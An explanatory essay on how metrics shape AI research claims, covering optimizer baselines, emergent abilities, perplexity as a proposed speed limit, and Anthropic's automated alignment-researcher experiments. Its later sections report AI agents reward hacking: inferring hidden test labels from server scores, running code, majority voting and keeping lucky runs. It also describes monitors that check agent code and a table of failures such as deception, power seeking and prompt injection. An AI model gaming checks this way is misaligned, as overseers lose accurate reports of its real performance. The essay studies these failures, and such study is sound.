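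To find out why, Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer's hyperparameters in the same way. Starting from settings close to those each optimizer's inventors had used, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. In one such search for AdamW, doubling the warm-up (the early steps during which the learning rate rises) and halving the batch size reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

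That difference looks tiny, but a small difference in loss can correspond to a substantial speedup. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's results for each model size,

L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β,

where D is the number of training *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads. If a new optimizer reaches some loss with D_new tokens, the curve shows how many tokens AdamW would need for the same loss, and the speedup is D_AdamW / D_new.

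As an invented example, suppose AdamW's loss is L(D) = 2.3 + D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of training text and D = 1 is the original amount. AdamW reaches a loss of 3.300 with the original amount and would reach 3.272 with 10% more. A rival that reaches 3.272 with the original amount therefore has a speedup of 1.1. On this curve, lowering the loss by 0.035, as the new warm-up and batch size did, corresponds to a speedup of about 1.13.

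No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned version of AdamW. The best results came from methods such as Muon and Soap, which treat the weights in a layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. Their speedup was largest on the smallest models. It was about 1.3 times on models of 300 to 520 million parameters and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

### How a weak baseline becomes a speedup

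The simplest way to inflate a speedup is to copy the baseline's settings from earlier work instead of tuning them. Several of the earlier papers took AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Suppose AdamW needs 10 billion tokens to reach a certain loss with the copied rate, and a new optimizer with well-chosen settings needs 5 billion, so its inventors report a speedup of 2. If AdamW also needs only 5 billion tokens with a better learning rate, the new optimizer is no faster. With the same copied rate, a real speedup of 1.3 would be reported as 2.6.

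Comparing two optimizers at the same settings can still favor one of them. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar method, so using either value for both favors the optimizer it suits best.

Even careful tuning can produce a weak baseline. Sophia's developers, who claimed a speedup of 2, searched for AdamW's best learning rate. However, their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made that rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

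Comparing runs before they finish can also mislead researchers into picking the one that will end up behind. The learning rate normally falls toward zero in the later part of a run, which lowers the loss further by an amount that differs between optimizers. Their loss curves can therefore cross, sometimes more than once. A weight decay that makes the loss fall quickly at first may also make it level off sooner. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

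Small models take less compute to test, but a speedup of 1.4 at 130 million parameters is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger. Wen and colleagues predicted from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The ranking also changed with the amount of text. Muon came first with up to four times the standard amount, but Soap and another method, Kron, overtook it at eight times.

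The remaining gain at 1.2 billion parameters may have little practical value. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the model trained with AdamW scored 67.15 and the one trained with Muon 66.98, so the lower loss did not lead to higher scores. Wen and colleagues also measured training in tokens rather than hours. They cite earlier findings that methods like Muon can keep the extra computation per step below 10%. An optimizer that reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 but takes 10% longer per token saves no time.

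There are reasons not to dismiss the new optimizers on this evidence. Repeating the hyperparameter search for every method at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues extrapolated from smaller models. They checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. If it worked less well for Muon, they have underestimated Muon's speedup. They trained no larger models, so their result for 7 billion parameters is an untested prediction. The Chinese company Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a far larger model. Such adoption, like revenue, is a later test of a claim, and laboratory comparisons cannot replace it.

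Semenov and colleagues compared optimizers at about the same time and got a different ranking. Mars and AdEMAMix, which adjust each weight separately, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main cause is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Each team chose batch sizes that suited its hardware. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradient, which helps more when batches are small. In larger experiments the two teams' batch sizes were closer, but their learning rates still differed by a factor of two or more.

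Both teams tried to make a fair comparison, and they agree on what loss means. They could settle much of the dispute by running each other's settings. Even then, someone choosing an optimizer would have to decide which batch size, model size and amount of text resemble the planned training run.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The choice of metric can alter a finding even when nobody disputes the baseline. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Scores on some tasks, including arithmetic, stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities really appear this way, tests on small models are a poor guide to what a larger model will do.

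Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then entirely right with probability pⁿ. For a 20-token answer, raising p from 0.90 to 0.98 raises this probability from 0.12 to 0.67.

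| Score | p = 0.90 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are right | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Average number of errors in 20 tokens | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that 5 tokens are all right | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Chance that 20 tokens are all right | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Chance that 100 tokens are all right | 0.00003 | 0.13 |

All five rows describe the same improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jumps in performance became gradual. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first in a multiple-choice question.

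The exact-match score is still valid, because someone who needs the sum of two numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit. For that person, the model does become useful rather suddenly. But the gradual score is better evidence about whether something abrupt happened inside the model.

Later researchers accepted part of this explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with gradual metrics. The scoring rule therefore can't account for every jump. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the listed wrong options as well as the right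 one, and the wrong options' probabilities are hard to forecast from the size of the training run.

Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes scored about the same on a task if they had the same pretraining loss. This strongly supports using loss as a general measure of capability. But they studied models straight after pretraining, and developers now rely much more on post-training.

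### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed making loss a shared measure of AI progress. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI systems mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that measuring how well a model predicts is therefore the best way to follow the field. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, though companies usually keep theirs secret.

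Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

This average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Raschka notes elsewhere that a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

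*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures are natural logarithms per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.69.

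OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out test set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With so few models the exact ratio is uncertain, but the change is very large.

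Nobody knows in advance how much ability a given fall in loss will bring, so this does not mean that AI became capable seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The figure of 0.76 became meaningful only after a model at that level had started to do new mathematics.

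Pachocki wants to use the measure for safety as well as for tracking progress. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Mowshowitz considers the measure useful despite its faults and quotes Cotra, who called it a natural measure to track and set limits on.

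Better methods let a company reach the same loss with less computation, which gives a limit on loss one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had assumed far more, so a limit based on their estimates would have been much too loose.

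### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's loss curve. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants.

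Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Faisal gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

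The metric also determines when progress seems to have happened. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would seem to have stood still for most of that period and then sped up in 2026, even though reinforcement learning produced large gains in capability scores in between. OpenAI says that written reasoning, which o1 and o3 depend on, does not reduce perplexity.

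Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would not affect. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that improvement did not depend on better pretraining (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

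If the same held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov thinks such a slowdown could still be worthwhile but doubts that the estimate would hold under a limit. Companies would probably put more effort into everything the limit did not cover, and the models in this sample come from a period without one.

### Which text, which tokens, and who reports the number

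Perplexity is always measured on a particular text. OpenAI measured it on its own code, and Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of the measurement. One possible reason is that newer models train on more code, so they may have improved faster on code than on other text. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, and Ivanov's results give this view some support. Ivanov's main estimate hardly changed whether he calculated perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other material, although results on single datasets varied more. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) earlier warned against assuming that results on one body of text carry over to others. Their benchmark, Paloma, measures how well a model predicts each of 546 kinds of English text and code.

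The result also depends on *tokenization*, the way a model's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 225 for each. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 225 / 250 = 0.90. If the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, its loss is 225 / 200 = 1.125. The second model looks worse only because it makes fewer, harder predictions.

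Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. The documentation of Marin, the open research project that includes the optimizer study, describes this method, whose unit is *bits per byte*. Both models in the example would score 225 / (1,000 × ln 2) = 0.32. Ivanov also adjusted for tokenization. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have done so when it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually produces fewer tokens, so without an adjustment the graph would make GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 look too small.

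Most of these problems are manageable if the goal is to track one company's models on one fixed text. A common limit across companies is much harder to set, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan warns that readers can compare only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, not their heights. A shared public text would make the numbers comparable, but models could then train on it. Ivanov avoided this contamination by using only text newer than the models' training data, which means replacing the test as new models arrive.

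A company under a limit would also have a reason to make its loss look worse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, describes this as his second objection, that changes to training could raise the loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it assigns zero probability to something that occurs.

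A company could use a less extreme trick, such as multiplying all of its model's probabilities by 0.9 and spreading the remaining 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. This raises the loss by up to −ln 0.9 = 0.105, enough to move a model from 0.76 to about 0.865. But the most likely token stays the same at every step, so the model would produce the same text if it always wrote the most likely token. An inspector with access to the model would notice something this crude. A change in the training method that had a similar effect would be harder to identify, since the inspector would have to judge why the company made it.

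Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing automated checks, so a badly designed check can teach a model reward hacking. Pachocki's proposal allows measurements other than loss, which could include a limit on what models can do after reinforcement learning.

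Kaplan would share loss figures but base limits on a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they require more decisions than loss does. Someone has to select the benchmarks behind the capability score, decide what counts as evading a monitor, and estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how much of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies to verify the measurements, because outsiders have no access to the most capable internal models.

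## An alignment problem with a single number: weak-to-strong supervision

Few alignment problems have a measure of success as simple as pretraining loss. Weak-to-strong supervision is an exception. It is "outcome-gradable", meaning that a single number on a held-out test measures success. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave this problem to a team of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents did far better than two human researchers. But the number depends on which models, data and labels people choose, and the researchers who ran the experiment also had to decide which ways of raising it were legitimate.

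### Training a student that is better than its teacher

Developers train today's models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. This will stop working well once models produce things that people can't evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying the problem with two models. A small model stands in for the human supervisors, and a larger one stands in for a future model more capable than its supervisors.

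The researchers first train the small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels. It then labels new examples and makes many mistakes. The large model, the student, learns from these flawed labels. For comparison, the researchers also train a copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score serves as the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

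PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the fully supervised student 80, PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the fully supervised student.

A student model can outperform its weaker teacher because it may already have most of the abilities the task requires, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, this typically closed about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Rewarding GPT-4 for confident answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would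 prefer, training on the labels alone usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The student was trained on a great deal of human writing, including human-level work on these tasks, but nobody can train a future model on examples of superhuman work. A future model will probably also be very good at predicting what people say, so it may copy its supervisors' mistakes more readily than today's large models copy the mistakes of small models.

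### Nine agents against two researchers

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family of open models. The main task was again to pick the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

The agents started from the code for those methods. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

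This is a large improvement at a low price. However, the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The two groups' efforts were also unequal, since two people working ten hours a day for a week put in 140 hours. The result shows that the agents beat a week of careful tuning, which is a narrower claim than Wen and colleagues' statement that the agents "outperform human researchers".

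The researchers also helped with ideas by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as combining weak-to-strong supervision with methods that need no labels. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, reports that their PGR in that condition was almost three times the human baseline, which puts it just below 0.69. A few short phrases from people may therefore account for more than a quarter of the final score, although this estimate is based on one team of nine agents in each condition. More detailed guidance, either a prescribed workflow or a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, made the agents less effective.

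People designed the test used in this research, and its design determined what a PGR of 0.97 meant. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, leaves this out in his newsletter *Import AI 454* when he calls proposing directions the only meaningful role that people played.

### How the models, the ceiling and the submissions affect PGR

PGR is sensitive to the ceiling. If the fully supervised student in the earlier example had scored 78 instead of 80, PGR would have been 15 / 18 = 0.83, even though the weakly supervised student was no better. Poor tuning of the ceiling model therefore inflates PGR, much as poor tuning of AdamW inflates the speedup of a rival optimizer. The claim that the agents closed almost the whole gap depends on the ceiling, but their advantage over the researchers does not. With the same teacher and the same ceiling, the agents gained 0.97 / 0.23, or about 4.2 times as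 many points as the researchers did, wherever the ceiling lies.

Some methods would also improve the fully supervised model that sets the ceiling. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 versions of the student and combines their predictions. Combining 16 fully supervised models would probably also beat a single one. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 79, PGR is 0.95. If the same technique raises the ceiling to 82, PGR falls to 0.86. Burns and colleagues added a training step that also helped the fully supervised model. They measured the ceiling again with that step included, and still found that PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points.

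The result also depends on the pair of models. Wen and colleagues wanted a large gap between the two, a teacher that did better than guessing, and models small enough to train in under two hours. A large gap makes PGR more stable. One point of test accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 if it is five. Other pairs could give quite different results, and it is hard to predict in which direction. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a larger student recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less on chess puzzles. Wen and colleagues also note that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

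The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set was used to guide the search as well as to score the result. Keeping the best of many tries then inflates the score, as it does for private entries on Arena. Burns and colleagues measured one form of this effect. When they stopped training a student at the point where it did best against the correct test labels, PGR rose by about five percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on language tasks. They too checked methods against the correct labels many times, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

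Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions reduced the problem only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents just planned their submissions more carefully.

### Human preferences as reference answers

An arithmetic problem has a correct answer, but the better of two chat answers is usually a matter of opinion. Wen and colleagues took the reference answers for training and for their main test from two datasets published by Nvidia, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Both contain people's judgments of chatbot answers and were heavily filtered.

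For the older dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) had about 1,000 people in the United States rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At first the raters agreed only moderately on helpfulness, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.465. Kappa rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions, for example on how to rate an answer to an unclear request, and dropped raters who often disagreed with the others. Removing the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings still differed too much raised it to 0.791. In all, the filtering discarded about half of the ratings.

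For the newer dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team averaged the three closest scores. Suppose five people give −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2. The three closest scores are 1, 1 and 2, so the dataset records that the second answer is slightly better, even though two of the five preferred the first. If the three closest scores differed by more than two points, the team dropped the pair, because the question might be "overly subjective" or the annotators might have missed something.

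Kappa for HelpSteer3 is 0.89, but it was measured after the filter had removed much of the disagreement. Filtering makes sense for training, since inconsistent labels are hard for a model to learn from. But it also removes many of the comparisons on which reasonable people differ from the test, so a good score is little evidence of performance on those.

The labels also reflect the instructions and the companies that managed the annotators. The criteria for code in the instructions included whether an answer had enough comments and followed established style. Annotators hired through Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those hired through another company, Translated, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that Translated's annotators had easier questions.

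A model could match such labels by learning to produce answers that merely look good. HelpSteer2 provides some evidence against this, since raters' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.94 with their correctness scores and only 0.08 with length. But the correctness scores are also the raters' opinions, so a convincing error could raise both scores.

Part of the chat test used data from *RM-Bench* and *RewardBench 2*, which have different standards from HelpSteer. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a model notices subtle differences in content when style favors the worse answer, and it reports that even leading models struggled to beat guessing in such cases. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) avoided judging answers by pairwise preference, which they considered subjective. For example, a program checks whether an answer follows precise instructions, and two language models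 must agree on whether an answer to a factual question is accurate. A student that does well on both these tests and HelpSteer has probably learned more than to prefer attractive formatting.

Random errors in the test labels do less harm to comparisons of training methods than one might expect, because they lower both the ceiling and the student's score and so partly cancel out. A consistent bias does not cancel, because the fully supervised model learns it too. A PGR of 1 would then mean that the student had learned the bias as thoroughly as the fully supervised model.

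### Which gains count as reward hacking

The agents raised their scores in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and when the researchers blocked one, the agents found others. On the mathematics task, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a similar coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also kept lucky training runs and built on them, and worked out some hidden test labels from the scores the server returned.

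Working out the hidden labels is cheating by any standard. Whether the other cases count as cheating depends on what the experiment is for. Running a program is an excellent way to find out whether it works, and a company sorting good code from bad would want the agent to do it. In this experiment, running the program is a hack because the teacher stands in for people supervising work they can't check, and a method that relies on checking the work avoids the problem under study.

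Taking the most common answer is even closer to normal practice. Malik and colleagues used a majority vote to pick out candidate correct answers to the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, then checked each one by hand. Keeping the best of several training runs is also routine if a developer chooses the run on one set of data and reports its score on another. However, the agents' scores came from the same data they had used to choose.

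Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the gamed entries and that they don't invalidate the results. Detecting them required someone to look at how each method worked, since a gamed entry could score as high as an honest one. Testing on less familiar data would not have been enough, because on mathematics and code the shortcuts also worked on test sets that the researchers had built to differ from the training data. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for locating reward hacks and finds that current research agents are not yet good enough at this.

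Some of the accepted methods raise a related question. One of them estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines the teacher's label with the student's own leaning. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the teacher says B, and the teacher is right about 60% of such examples. By Bayes' rule,

P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61,

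so the new training label favors A. The method overrules the teacher when the student's confidence exceeds the teacher's reliability. That is useful if the student simply knows more. But the teacher stands in for people and the student for a very capable AI, which might also disagree with people because it wants something else. In this experiment the correct labels showed that overruling the teacher usually helped. Nobody would have such labels for work that people can't judge.

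### Mathematics, code and a production model

To test whether the methods worked on other tasks, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the mathematics and code tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was still about twice the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

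These results are good evidence that the best method's success on the chat test was not luck. They also show how much the choice of task matters. The method's average PGR over the three tasks is 0.79, but someone who needs a method that works everywhere might prefer to report its lowest score, 0.47.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as the one that combines the teacher's labels with the student's leanings, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 has not been tested this way, although Anthropic's announcement calls the tested method the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the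 best method failed in production.

Bayes' rule helps explain the failure. If the student had given answer A only a 52% chance in the example above, the result would have been 0.42, and the label would still have favored the teacher's choice, B. Wen and colleagues found that the production model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They suspect that their way of eliciting these preferences was too crude, because it made the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

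### Is evaluation the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals". They think researchers should now look for measures that agents can optimize without overfitting (finding tricks that work only on one dataset or model). They recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and then testing the results on new ones.

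The results on code support this. The method had a nearly perfect PGR on chat preferences but recovered less than half of the gap on code, a weakness that a broader measure would have revealed. The reward hacking also supports it, since the researchers had to keep repairing their test. Bowkis and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of early automation, and they likewise expect people at this stage to judge whether results generalize and whether agents are exploiting a metric.

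The production result fits less well. A better evaluation would have detected the failure sooner but not fixed it. If Wen and colleagues are right about the cause, someone still had to find a better way to draw out the model's preferences, which requires proposing and executing ideas. The agents might have found one if they had worked on the production model directly, but nobody has tried this. In production, developers also care about things that are harder to measure, such as whether a method works with their existing systems. And the agents' large gain from human directions suggests that generating varied ideas remains an unsolved problem, even for a task with a clear score.

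The experiment also does not show whether agents could design the evaluations themselves. Li and colleagues tested this by having an agent build benchmarks of research skills and revise them over ten rounds. In one run without human direction, the agent chose its own subject and built a benchmark so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. Li and colleagues then asked for a benchmark on whether a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1% when the agent building the benchmark had only a brief statement of the goal, and 65.9% when it had detailed instructions and selected source material. For a benchmark on avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the same help lowered the score only from 90.7% to 84.4%.

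An agent can lower scores on a benchmark by setting impossible tasks, so a hard benchmark may not be valid. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model review every version, and the unaided agent's versions failed this review more often. In one case, the reviewing model found that notes in the supposedly neutral evidence gave away the answers. These results suggest that people still contribute a lot to designing evaluations. But the results come from very few runs, with ten tasks in each benchmark, and the reviewer was the same model that had built the benchmarks. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

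The agents working on weak-to-strong supervision didn't need to invent a measure, because Burns and colleagues had already defined PGR. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows that deception and other common alignment failures can have benchmarks too. But PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. Researchers can calculate it for chat preferences, mathematics and code, where they already have labels, but not for the superhuman work the experiment is meant to represent. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for signs of success that need no labels, such as consistent answers to related questions. A student that had learned to imitate its supervisors' mistakes could also be consistent, so researchers would still have to judge how far to trust such signs.

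## Ten alignment failures scored by benchmarks

Deception, sycophancy and other common alignment failures have no single agreed measure like PGR. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had used sets of public benchmarks to find training methods that reduce ten of these failures in small models. They consider this work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

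Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". This wording is more accurate because people chose the failures, benchmarks, models and pass marks beforehand, and language models graded many of the answers.

### How the agents searched

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a larger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

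A separate program ran the benchmarks on the trained model and returned the scores. The agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks per failure but never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure secret, to test whether a method worked on unfamiliar material.

| Failure | Behavior that counts as the failure | Secret benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | A new dataset with repeated pushback |
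| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new type of attack and another rubric |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for needless advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries |
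| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | New occupations and a two-person scene |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | Another regulation from the same benchmark |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Text adventures that pit reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The last test was Petri, an open-source tool for simulated conversations. A model called the auditor invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model grades the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. For jailbreaks, the auditor might disguise a harmful request as role-play. The judge gives a 1 for a clear refusal, 5 to 7 for meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 for concrete help.

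According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and lowered the Petri score in almost every comparison.

### Agents against researchers who could not iterate

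Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's capabilities and scored above zero.

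However, the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the highest of 150 noisy scores likely overstates how well that method works.

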